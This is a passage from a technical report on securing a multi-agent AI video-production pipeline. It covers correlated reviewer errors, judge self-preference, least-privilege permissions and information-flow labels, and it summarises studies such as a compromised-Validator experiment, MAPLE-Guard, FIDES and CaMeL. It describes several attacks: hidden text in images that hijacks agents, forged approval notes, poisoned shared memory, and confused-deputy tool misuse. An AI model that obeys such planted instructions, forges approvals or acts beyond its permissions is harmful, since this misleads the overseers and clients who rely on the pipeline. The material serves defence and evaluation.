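The formula *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) follows from the definition of correlation. The joint miss rate minus *p*² is the covariance, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of each reviewer's misses, so dividing the first by the second gives *ρ*. With *p* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.6, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, so both reviewers miss 6.4% of faults, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

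| Correlation *ρ* | Faults both reviewers miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a single reviewer with a miss rate of 5% would do better than the pair.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to see. If 90% of faults are obvious and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while 10% are subtle and each reviewer misses 82% of those, each reviewer misses 10% of faults overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, two reviewers both miss 6.8% of all faults, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. An attacker can make this worse by searching for subtle faults.

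The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. GroundShot and MVAgent both use VLMs to inspect footage, but neither study measures how often two VLM reviewers miss the same fault. The nearest evidence comes from Pitre and colleagues' text debates, in which teams using a single model had more recovery failures than mixed teams. The researchers suggest that shared blind spots may explain the difference. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Both findings are consistent with correlated errors, but debating agents also influence one another, which reviewers working separately don't do.

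### Can a model judge its own kind fairly?

A reviewer could also favor output from its own model family. Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score narrative plans from versions of MVAgent that ran on three different models, and the version running on GPT-5.4 came first on all six criteria. It may have written the best plans, or the judge may have scored its own style more favorably. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but human ratings of the same plans would help. Without them, a studio has reason to be cautious about a Reviewer that runs on the same model as the Writer.

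The evidence that the content under review can sway a VLM is stronger. The *Repeat-After-Me* attack needed only one line of text in an image. Chen, Tsai and colleagues did not test whether the attack could change a reviewer's verdict, but a Reviewer built on one of the models they attacked reads images the same way. Switching to a different model would help only partly, since some of the lines also worked on models they were not developed on.

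Other agents' opinions have a similar effect without any attacker. Pitre and colleagues found that agents made fewer reasoning errors but more consensus errors after seeing each other's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where peer criticism suppressed a minority view. Two reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before either sees the other's.

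### The case for a reviewer agent, and the case against

A reviewer has a narrower task than the agent that made the clip, which can improve its work. Cemri and colleagues tested how more guidance affected the model that labelled their traces. Given only the definitions, the model found 62% of the failures that human experts had marked. With a few worked examples, it found 77% and raised fewer false alarms. Examples of rejected clips might help a Reviewer in the same way, although missing 23% of failures in text is still a high rate.

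Fresh context helps because the agent that wrote a prompt for a silver camera may assume that the picture shows one. In *REEL* (2026), the checker receives the request and the reference images, and judges the new picture from its pixels instead of taking the generation prompt as proof.

When Lai and colleagues removed the review and repair steps from GroundShot, a video generation system, the main consistency score fell from 0.426 to 0.387. The score for each character's or object's worst match fell more sharply, from 0.264 to 0.214. The steps required little extra generation, because 83.1% of shots passed the first time and the system averaged 1.2 generation calls per shot. A reviewer agent is therefore worth having for ordinary visual faults, especially the occasional very bad clip.

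The argument against relying on a reviewer agent is strongest when the fault lies in its inputs. If the product sheet gives a false battery life, ten more reviewers with the same sheet would also accept a caption that repeats it. Pitre and colleagues' results suggest that the money for extra reviewers would be better spent on retrieval. On two sets of questions, letting the agents retrieve evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, a far larger effect than any change to the team's structure.

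A reviewer gives attackers another target. It has to open every asset, including poisoned ones, and its notes go back to the agents that make repairs. In CineCrew, information from rejected clips also enters the shared Rulebook. A hijacked Reviewer could accept a bad cut or plant an instruction in the feedback on a good one. The damage depends on what its approval allows other agents to do.

Even an uncompromised Reviewer can misdirect a repair. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models a system's final answer along with the correct one, and the judges could still disagree about why the system had failed. If the Reviewer blames the prompt when the reference is at fault, the Generator will use its retries to fix the prompt.

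### Fixed checks and people

A program can detect many faults without judgement. For example, it can check that a clip lasts 15 seconds, that the licence covers the country of release, and that the battery life in the caption matches the manufacturer's record. *Maat* (2026) applies this idea to teams of agents by testing each handoff against an explicit contract before the next agent uses it. With the same version and settings, the same handoff always gets the same verdict.

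Such a program doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and faint text in a photograph can't make it accept 20 as equal to 12. But it checks only what somebody thought to write down. It would pass a wrong number that also appears in the manufacturer's record, and it can't easily tell whether an actor's face has changed between shots. A sensible order is to run the fixed checks first and leave the visual questions to the Reviewer.

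A person does better than a reviewer agent when the answer isn't in the library. Someone at the agency can ask the client what "in black" meant, or compare the picture with the real camera. People also have to make the decisions that depend on taste or the client's reputation.

Human reviewers have limited attention, and NVIDIA's testers have warned that people who must approve everything stop looking. The agency should have them focus on material where an error would spread furthest, for instance by comparing the product sheet with the real camera.

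## Which agent may read, write and publish

A hijacked Reviewer can do far more damage if its approval alone is enough to publish a cut on the brand's channels. Software outside the agents can prevent this by controlling which files each agent may open, which it may change and whether it may publish. It refuses an upload by the Writer whether an attacker has hijacked the Writer or the Writer has misread its task, so it doesn't need to detect the attack.

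The software must identify which agent sent each request. An agent's *identity* is a name that no other agent shares. *Authentication* checks that a request comes from the agent it names, usually with a key that only that agent holds. *Authorization* determines whether the agent is allowed to do what it requests. A Generator that proves its identity and then tries to publish passes authentication but fails authorization, because it isn't allowed to publish.

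### One account for six agents

The quickest way to set up the camera pipeline is to give all six agents the same service account, a login for software instead of a person. The library then records every action under one name. If the product photograph changes, the log shows only that "pipeline" changed it. Nobody can tell whether Intake filed a new version, the Editor overwrote the old one by mistake or an attacker acted through the Writer. The agency also can't suspend one agent without stopping the other five.

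Shared logins cause the same problem among people. In *Preventing the next workflow break-in*, Romanek quotes Simon Ingram of the technology company Ionoco on customers who put sensitive game-show material online behind a single password, email the password around, and then have no idea who has watched or downloaded the material.

Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts recommends that developers give every agent its own keys or certificates. A registry lists the permitted agents, and the system refuses any key that isn't on it. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share.

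Giving each agent its own identity improves the log, but the log still doesn't show who was behind an action. If text in a script hijacks the Writer, the log correctly records a change by the Writer, and the entry looks normal. The entry does narrow the investigation to one agent and the files it had read, and signed file histories can add to that record.

### The confused deputy

*Least privilege* means giving each agent only the access its work requires. *Separation of duties* means dividing a risky action so that no agent can complete it alone. For example, the agent that makes a cut can't accept it, and the agent that accepts it can't upload it.

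Both principles limit the harm from a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority for them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. The junior editor exploits a confused deputy by asking the Editor agent for "a few reference shots" and getting pictures of an unreleased product. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* demonstrated the pattern on a commercial platform, where a user persuaded an agent to misuse its own tool. The platform's built-in guardrail stopped the attack once the testers switched it on.

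The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical procurement case. A company gives an agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Later, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments without breaking into the financial systems.

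One remedy is to limit the agent to actions that both it and the person asking are allowed to take:

effective access = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

If an agent can access only what both it and the person making the request are allowed to access, the Editor agent could open the folder of unreleased products for a senior producer but not for a junior editor. This works only if the pipeline keeps track of who made the original request when one agent passes work to another.

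An instruction telling the Publisher to upload only accepted cuts is not a permission in this sense, because text that hijacks the Publisher can override it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, finds many designs moving toward boundaries enforced by the system's structure instead of by prompts.

### A permission table for the camera campaign

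The table below applies least privilege to the six agents. Every permission covers only the camera campaign, so no agent can open another client's files.

| Agent | Raw intake | Working files | Approved assets | Configuration files | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read, add | Write product sheet drafts | None | Read its own | No |
| Writer | None | Write scripts and shot lists | Read | Read its own | No |
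| Generator | None | Read shot lists, write keyframes and clips | Read | Read its own | No |
| Editor | None | Read scripts and clips, write cuts and captions | Read | Read its own | No |
| Reviewer | Read | Read, write review notes | Read | Read its own | No |
| Publisher | None | None | Read accepted cuts and captions | Read its own | Campaign's channels only |

No agent can write to the approved assets. A small program without a language model moves items from an agent's working space into the shared library, a step called *promotion*. Every item needs the Reviewer's acceptance, and the product photograph, the product sheet and the final cuts also need a person's. The program stores a hash of each accepted file, and the upload tool refuses any cut whose hash doesn't match. If the Editor changes a cut after it is accepted, someone has to accept it again.

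Only people can change configuration files. This rule would have blocked the attack that overwrote OpenClaw's TOOLS.md, but it is awkward for a system like CineCrew, whose Production Rulebook grows during the job. A studio could treat each new entry as a promotion, though this would slow learning.

Suppose the supplier's photograph contains the line of faint text telling Intake to get pictures of another client's unreleased phone. Intake tries to follow the instruction but doesn't have access to that folder in the library. It can still leak anything it is allowed to read, including the brief for the camera, because it has web access and can put data in a web address it requests. The agency could split Intake's work between two agents, so that the one that opens supplier files can't reach the web.

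Promotion doesn't remove the text from the photograph, so if the Reviewer and the employee both overlook it, the Generator reads it later. A hijacked Generator could spoil keyframes, but it couldn't publish them or open the other client's folder.

The table doesn't stop a false battery life from reaching the Writer, because Intake is supposed to write the product sheet and the Writer is supposed to read it. If derived assets inherited trust marks, later agents could at least see where the number came from.

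The permissions in the table also limit the harm from a forged approval note. Suppose a hijacked Editor writes in a working file that the Reviewer has accepted cut 3 and that the client wants it online tonight. If the Publisher could read working files, it might act on the note and become a confused deputy. The permissions prevent it from opening the note, and cut 3 isn't among the approved assets. The Editor could also hide the message in the caption of another cut that the Reviewer accepts. The Publisher might then try to upload cut 3, but it can't access the file, and the upload tool has no matching hash.

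A hijacked Reviewer is harder to stop because its acceptance really does come from the Reviewer. Only checks that don't rely on the Reviewer, such as the person's approval, still protect the pipeline.

### Four agents and a compromised Validator

Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested such an independent check in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (September 2026). They built a pipeline with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. A Supervisor, an ordinary program, passes each task to a Researcher that retrieves documents. A Validator then approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries it out if it is approved. The tasks act on a database of 1,000 email records, so an unauthorised action leaves a visible change.

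The researchers labelled 36 tasks as safe and 24 as unsafe, then ran all 60 with three random seeds, for 180 trials in each condition. In the attack they call memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaces the Validator and forges approvals without calling the language model. In the other attack, the Researcher retrieves a document claiming that the task is already approved, much like the Editor's forged note.

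The defence consists of two checks before the Executor acts. A signed token, valid for one task and one use, shows that the approval was made with the pipeline's secret key. A separate program called the *policy oracle*, which never reads the retrieved documents, looks up whether the proposed action is permitted on the records involved.

| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
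|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |

Without the checks, memory poisoning reached execution in every trial. The design almost guarantees this, since the routine always approves and the Executor then checks nothing. The more informative result is that the two checks stopped every unsafe task without blocking a safe one. The Judgment Bypass Rate, the share of unsafe tasks for which an attack got around the Validator's review, stayed at 100% for memory poisoning with the checks on. The Validator was therefore just as compromised but could no longer cause harm.

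Safin and colleagues ran an *ablation*, removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that the policy oracle provided the protection against an attacker who had the signing key. The token check alone gave the same results as no protection, because the attacker could sign anything, while the policy oracle alone gave the same results as both checks. The ablation used one seed, with 60 trials per condition. It didn't test attackers without the key, whose forged or reused approvals the tokens should block. In the camera campaign, the Reviewer's signature on a cut therefore shouldn't be enough to publish it.

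The oracle's perfect score should be discounted somewhat. Its original policy copied the researchers' grading labels, so it couldn't be wrong. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. However, the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the two agreed in all 60 cases. A studio's rules will probably have gaps. They can cover the channel, the campaign, the release date and the file's hash, but not whether a scene is misleading.

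The forged approval never led to an unsafe action, even without the checks, because the Validator treated it as suspicious. But the Validator also rejected about half of the safe tasks that came with such a document. An attacker who can't get a bad cut published might therefore use forged notes to delay good ones before a launch. The rejection rate for safe tasks was 59.3% without the checks and 49.1% with them, but the checks didn't cause this drop, because they can only block tasks that the Validator has approved. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 28.1% to 70.0%.

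Adding an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator reduced these false rejections. The Observer is another call to the same model, with instructions to delete claims of prior approval and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% (53 of 108 trials) to 7.4% (8 of 108). With the Observer in place, the Validator approved unsafe tasks in 3 of 72 trials, up from none, but the policy check stopped all three.

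The forged approvals were easy for the Observer to detect because they made explicit claims about confidence and origin. In a separate test on 120 documents, it distinguished the altered ones from the clean ones without error. It might miss a subtler note, such as one mentioning that "the client was happy with Tuesday's version". The containment result is more likely to carry over to a media pipeline because the policy oracle doesn't depend on detection, though so far the result comes from one model and one arrangement of agents.

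### Checking notes before agents share them

A policy on uploads doesn't protect the notes that agents keep and share. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) checks a note when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and before another agent reuses it.

The guard computes a risk score from eight signals:

risk = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₈*r*₈

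Each signal *r* lies between 0 and 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The note's origin has the largest weight, 0.24, followed by signs that it has passed through other agents, at 0.20. Other signals include claims that someone has verified the note and instructions for agents to prefer it. Fixed rules compute all of this without a language model, so instructions hidden in a note can't make the guard approve it.

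Promotion has the strictest limit. A total score of 0.34 is enough to block it, compared with 0.48 for retrieval. The promotion check also blocks any note still marked as external material, whatever its score.

Many simpler defences only filter notes at retrieval. Xiong and colleagues compared that approach with using all four checks, keeping the risk score and the information about each note the same. The agents, based on a Gemma model, had to choose actions in software applications.

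| Version | Tasks with enough correct answers | Honest agents' answers that used poisoned notes and failed |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval check only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four checks, no feedback on correctness | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The last row matters most for a studio. In the full version, the guard receives feedback after each task on whether the answer was correct, and it lowers its trust in notes that contributed to failures. The researchers took this feedback from the benchmark's answer key. Without feedback, the four checks did only slightly better than retrieval filtering with feedback. An advertising agency has no answer key, and the closest substitute, the Reviewer's verdict, may be wrong for the same reason as the note.

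Promotion was also the most important checkpoint in a test on long conversation histories. Removing it reduced the share of successful tasks from 73.6% to 60.0% and raised the damage caused by poisoned notes from 0.9% to 14.5%. This fits the camera pipeline, where a false entry in the Writer's private notes misleads one agent but the same entry in the product sheet misleads nearly all of them.

MAPLE-Guard did poorly in some other tests. Against attacks through tool results on the Gemma model, 33.3% of tasks succeeded with MAPLE-Guard, compared with 60.5% with PIGuard, a detector that screens retrieved text for injections. More tasks succeeded with the two combined than with either alone on both sets of tasks where the researchers tried this. But on one set, poisoned notes did more damage with the combination (1.7%) than with MAPLE-Guard alone (0.7%). In groups of 30 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced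 the damage only from 26.5% to 23.2%.

Without an attack, the guard changed the success rate by −1.5 to +7.0 percentage points, so it rarely interferes with normal work. The experiments cover text notes, and in most of them the attacker doesn't know about the guard. They also rely on accurate records of each note's origin, which require agents to have separate identities. If six agents write under one account, the guard can't distinguish a note by Intake from one by the Editor.

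### What the film industry recommends

Film studios already have a design for this kind of access control, the Common Security Architecture for Production (CSAP). MovieLabs, a technology organisation that the major Hollywood studios run together, developed it. MovieLabs' *Production Security* contrasts CSAP with the older approach of protecting a building or network from outsiders, which fails when freelancers work from home, vendors share cloud storage and an attacker may already be inside.

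CSAP is a form of *zero trust*, which assumes that someone has already breached the infrastructure. Every user, device and service has to authenticate before taking part, both sides of a connection verify each other, and a policy has to authorise each activity. The system that confirms identities is separate from the one that grants access, so someone who steals the Editor's key can pose as the Editor but can do only what the policy currently allows the Editor to do.

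The architecture has three security levels, 100, 200 and 300, with increasingly fine-grained controls. A production can choose a level for one type of content or a single asset. For example, an agency might put assets for an unreleased phone at level 300 and those for last year's camera at level 100.

An AI agent fits this scheme as another service with its own identity, and the six-agent permission table could serve as its policy. MovieLabs has not published this application of the design, and the documentation dates from August 2023. CSAP controls whether the Writer may open a script but does not address whether text in the script might hijack the agent.

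MovieLabs' *Building Foundations for Trusted and Reliable AI in Media Creation Workflows* (July 2026) describes the organisation's work on trusted interactions among people, systems and AI agents. MovieLabs says that it "will document recommended practices" on authentication, authorization, identity and oversight. Until it does, studios that deploy agents have to write their own rules.

The Trusted Partner Network, which assesses the security of film and television vendors, reports more basic failures. Its April announcement, *New Report from the MPA’s Content Security Initiative Links Control Failures* (2026), says the network issued more security alerts in the first quarter than in all of 2025. The recurring causes were stolen credentials, inconsistent use of multi-factor authentication, insecure settings and late updates. Access management was among the weakest areas, and the industry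 doesn't yet widely use zero trust. Neither the announcement nor TV Technology's article on the network's later awareness campaign, *NABA Joins Trusted Partner Network's Fix It or Risk It Campaign*, mentions AI agents. Still, a vendor whose staff share passwords is unlikely to manage separate keys for six agents.

Some broadcast equipment can't take part in such a scheme. In NewscastStudio's *Why ‘zero trust’ means something different in live production* (2026), Jamie Horner of Providius explains that many devices don't support modern authentication, so operators have to monitor the devices' behaviour, settings and network traffic instead. An old video encoder, for example, can't check which agent is sending it a command, so a gateway in front of it would have to.

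### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

A studio could also use general security frameworks. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 of them against 193 threats to such systems. The agentic guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and also scored highest for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office scored highest for development and operation. The frameworks' coverage was weakest for unpredictable agent behaviour and data leakage.

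The evidence for the ranking is weak. A generative AI system produced about 1,700 candidate threats from a technical description of agent systems. One certified professional did the initial expert review, and the team was still reviewing the literature on each threat when it published. A language model may list many variations of one problem and miss another, and either error would change the percentages.

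The OWASP guidance's 65.3% is probably a share of the maximum score on Nguyen and colleagues' three-point scale, not the share of threats it fully addresses. If it fully addressed 65.3% of the threats, it would cover a majority of at least one category, and Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework does. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, a framework that addressed nothing would still get 33%. The comparison is a reasonable guide to which document to read first, but it doesn't measure how many attacks a studio would prevent by following that document.

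### Delay, approval fatigue and widening permissions

Access controls slow work down. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that agent security involves trade-offs with usability and user friction. In the camera campaign, correcting a caption changes the file's hash, so a cut that was ready at six in the evening must be accepted again by someone who may have gone home. People on deadline find ways around such obstacles. Tom Holmes of the storage company LucidLink, whom Romanek also interviewed, argues that staff won't look for insecure workarounds if secure storage feels like a local drive.

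Human approvers also have limited capacity. An agency running 20 such campaigns a week would have to make 580 decisions a week if it required human approval for the supplier's photograph and all 28 assets derived from it. Approving only the photograph, the product sheet and the three cuts would take 100. The *Model AI Governance Framework (MGF) for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

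The habit NVIDIA's testers warned about, approving without looking, is usually called *approval fatigue*. Nguyen and colleagues describe how attackers could exploit it by submitting a dangerous request during a busy period. They also point to systems that carry out a request automatically if nobody responds in time. A request with a two-hour limit that arrives on Friday evening would go through before anyone returned on Monday. Systems should therefore treat silence as a refusal, even if this occasionally delays a launch.

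The approval screen can mislead even an attentive person. A button labelled "Publish cut 3" may also change the link under the video and notify a mailing list. Nguyen and colleagues warn that with several agents, each screen may show only part of the chain of actions. The person at the agency should see the exact cut, caption, link, channel and release time, and the upload tool should do only what the screen shows.

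The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that designers or operators, not the agents, decide which actions need a person's approval, and that high-impact actions always require it. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would exclude most work on an unreleased film. A studio that uses agents for such work anyway has more reason to keep a person between the agents and the public channels.

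Permissions also tend to widen over time. For example, a technician might give the Editor access to the brand's channels when the Publisher fails on launch night. If nobody removes that access, an attacker who hijacks the Editor six months later can publish without going through the Reviewer or the Publisher. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, a new authorization check for each request and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. Comparing the permission table with the access log once a month can also reveal access that an agent no longer needs. If the Generator hasn't opened a folder since March, it probably doesn't need access to it.

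## Limiting what untrusted assets can influence

An agent with only the permissions it needs can still misuse them. The Publisher is allowed to upload accepted cuts and fill in the link under each video, so text hidden in a caption could make it enter an attacker's link. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested this kind of restriction by giving each of its six agents only the tools for its role. Malicious instructions in documents and tool results still succeeded in 34% of attempts, down from 43%, and the success rate for instructions in messages between agents stayed at 31%.

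*Information-flow control* addresses this gap. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to whatever an agent makes from it, and checks the labels before an agent acts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with access control, which only allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. Labels stay with the data after the agent receives it.

### The lowest label wins

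An integrity label records how far the pipeline trusts an asset's sources. In the simplest scheme, 1 means trusted and 0 means untrusted. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that persist from one request to the next, traces the idea to Biba's 1977 integrity rule, under which untrusted data must not affect an action that needs trusted input. To apply the rule, the software gives a derived asset *d* the lowest label among everything that went into it:

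*L*(*d*) = min{*L*(*a*₁), …, *L*(*a*ₙ), *L*(prompt), *L*(model), *L*(tool output)}

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the ingredients. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write the same rule for two inputs as ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>, where ⊔, called a join, gives the more restrictive label.

In the camera campaign, the supplier's photograph gets 0 because it comes from outside. The client's brief, the agency's instructions and the approved models get 1.

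| New asset | Labels of what went into it | Its label |
|---|---|---|
| Product sheet | Photograph 0, web page 0, instructions 1, model 1 | 0 |
| Script and shot list | Brief 1, product sheet 0, model 1 | 0 |
| 12 keyframes | Photograph 0, product sheet 0, shot list 0, image model 1 | 0 |
| 12 clips | Keyframe 0, prompt 0, video model 1 | 0 |
| 3 cuts | Clips 0, captions 0, licensed music 1 | 0 |

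All 28 assets derived from the photograph are untrusted, and so are the script and shot list, because the Writer had read the product sheet. If the Publisher could upload only trusted assets, it could never publish the campaign. Raising the photograph's label to 1 wouldn't help, because Intake also used a web page for the product sheet. If an adapter came from a public site, every picture made with it would also be labeled 0, even if all the references were trusted.

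A separate label can list who may see an asset. A derived asset's label then lists only the readers who may see every asset used to make it. Suppose the agency and the camera client may see the product sheet, while the agency and another client may see pictures of an unreleased phone. Only the agency may see a draft that uses both, so the software would block sending it to either client.

### Label creep

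*Label creep* is the spread of restrictive labels through a system. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it without language models. They divided tasks of up to 20 tool calls among several agents. Some calls introduced a "sensitive" label, and every agent that received the labeled data kept the label. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block those calls. The simulation covers confidentiality, but integrity labels spread by the same rule.

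With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central agent lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, and a ring lost about 3 points more. A mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, matched the ideal. The central agent picks up the labels of everything it passes on. The Director in FRAMEWORKERS could have this problem, because it plans from summaries of all the work.

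However, a mesh has many more connections to monitor, with 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive calls to the same few agents reduced the loss in every layout. A studio could apply this by letting only Intake open supplier files and web pages. It could also start each job with fresh agents so that labels don't carry over from the last job. But even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

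More precise tracking would help in some cases. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. If the Writer had the product sheet in its context but used only the brief to write a scene, the scene could keep a label of 1. The method can't help with a keyframe that is supposed to look like the photograph, because the photograph has to influence it.

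### Checks that can raise a label

*Endorsement* is a defined check that allows the software to raise an asset's integrity label. Each endorsement should record what the check covered, because a photograph free of hidden text can still show the wrong camera.

| Check | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding: making a new file from the pixels alone | Metadata, embedded scripts, some fine alterations | Readable text, text that appears after shrinking, the wrong camera |
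| Viewing by a person | Obvious instructions, a product the person knows is wrong | Faint text, fine alterations, plausible errors |
| Extraction of typed fields | Free text and any instructions in it | False values of the right type |
| Comparison with an independent record | Values that differ from the record | Errors in both, and anything the record omits |

Re-encoding is cheap, but it shouldn't raise an image's label by itself, because hidden instructions often survived compression in the *Repeat-After-Me* tests.

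A person reviewing a picture can miss faint text that some models still follow. The viewing tool could show the picture with increased contrast and at thumbnail size, but this would not reveal alterations that only a model detects.

Human endorsement saves work. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Otherwise, the user has to approve each one separately. The risk is that one mistaken endorsement lets the agent do all ten.

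Typed fields limit how much information outside material can pass on. Costa and colleagues rank types by the information they can carry, from a yes/no value through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A field with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. For the camera, a yes/no field for waterproofing carries 1 bit, a choice of eight colours carries 3, and a battery life from 1 to 64 hours carries 6. These 10 bits are too few to hold a written instruction, but the fields can still carry a false value, such as a battery life of 20 hours instead of 12.

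The argument is sound, but Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark runs because most of the tasks didn't need it. The feature also doesn't cover free text such as a product description. An agency could have Intake choose the product's name from the client's own list, but a person would have to check the description.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

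Endorsement lets an agent use outside material as trusted input. Another approach is to keep the material away from the model that chooses actions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the *dual-model pattern*, usually called the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose the agency asks for the battery life in the caption of cut 1:

1. A *privileged model* receives the request. It can call tools but never sees outside material.
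2. It asks a *quarantined model*, which has no tools, to find the battery life in the supplier's document.
3. Software stores the answer under a name such as VALUE1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
4. The privileged model calls the caption tool with VALUE1, and the software inserts the stored text.

An instruction in the document can change VALUE1, but it can't make the quarantined model upload a file. The changed value can still do harm. If the task is to email a draft to the address in the document, an attacker can substitute another address without changing any step.

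CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, adds checks on such values. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python, using only the trusted request. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a policy, which could refuse an email address from a supplier's document but accept one that the user typed.

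FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one action at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides only the parts that would lower the label of the planner's context and replaces them with placeholder names. The planner can send the hidden values to a quarantined model or read them itself. Reading one makes the whole context untrusted, and the software then blocks actions that need a trusted decision. Another policy allows data to leave the system only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

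This confidentiality protection covers the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the protection is weakest where an attacker can easily turn data into choices. For example, if the agent publishes cut 1 when a secret phone folds and cut 2 when it doesn't, the choice reveals whether the phone folds, even though the agent copies no text. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because blocking such leaks would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

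### Fewer attacks, and fewer completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The completion rates come from separate runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
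| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stop the attacks, and hiding untrusted values lets the agent do more work under those checks. Full protection still reduces task completion from about 82% with the ordinary agent to 52%, weighted by the number of tasks in each area. Using a stronger model, o1, raised the protected system's travel score from 41% to 68%.

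The zeros exclude a few attacks that the benchmark counted as successful even with the checks on. Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting each case. One type they excluded changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking anything. Excluding it is reasonable for a test of hijacking, but in an advertisement a changed caption may be what the attacker wants.

Many of the blocked banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Media agents do this whenever they work from a brief, so the brief needs a trusted label. Anyone who can edit the brief can therefore direct the agents.

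Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed with both CaMeL and the researchers' extension because the plans didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably produce better plans. CaMeL and FIDES were tested with different models, so their similar completion rates don't show that they perform equally well.

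The extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as "no upload until a person has approved the cut". In a computer security scenario, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't easily express them, so the result shows what the extension adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL would fail in practice.

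Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates exaggerate how much security measures reduce an agent's usefulness, because benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely, while real agents often ask a person before each important action. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that it can look for a permitted way to complete the task. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every important action.

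Comparing Prudentia with FIDES is fairer for an agency that already requires approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals across the benchmark (19.2 compared with 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Both counts assume the person approves correctly.

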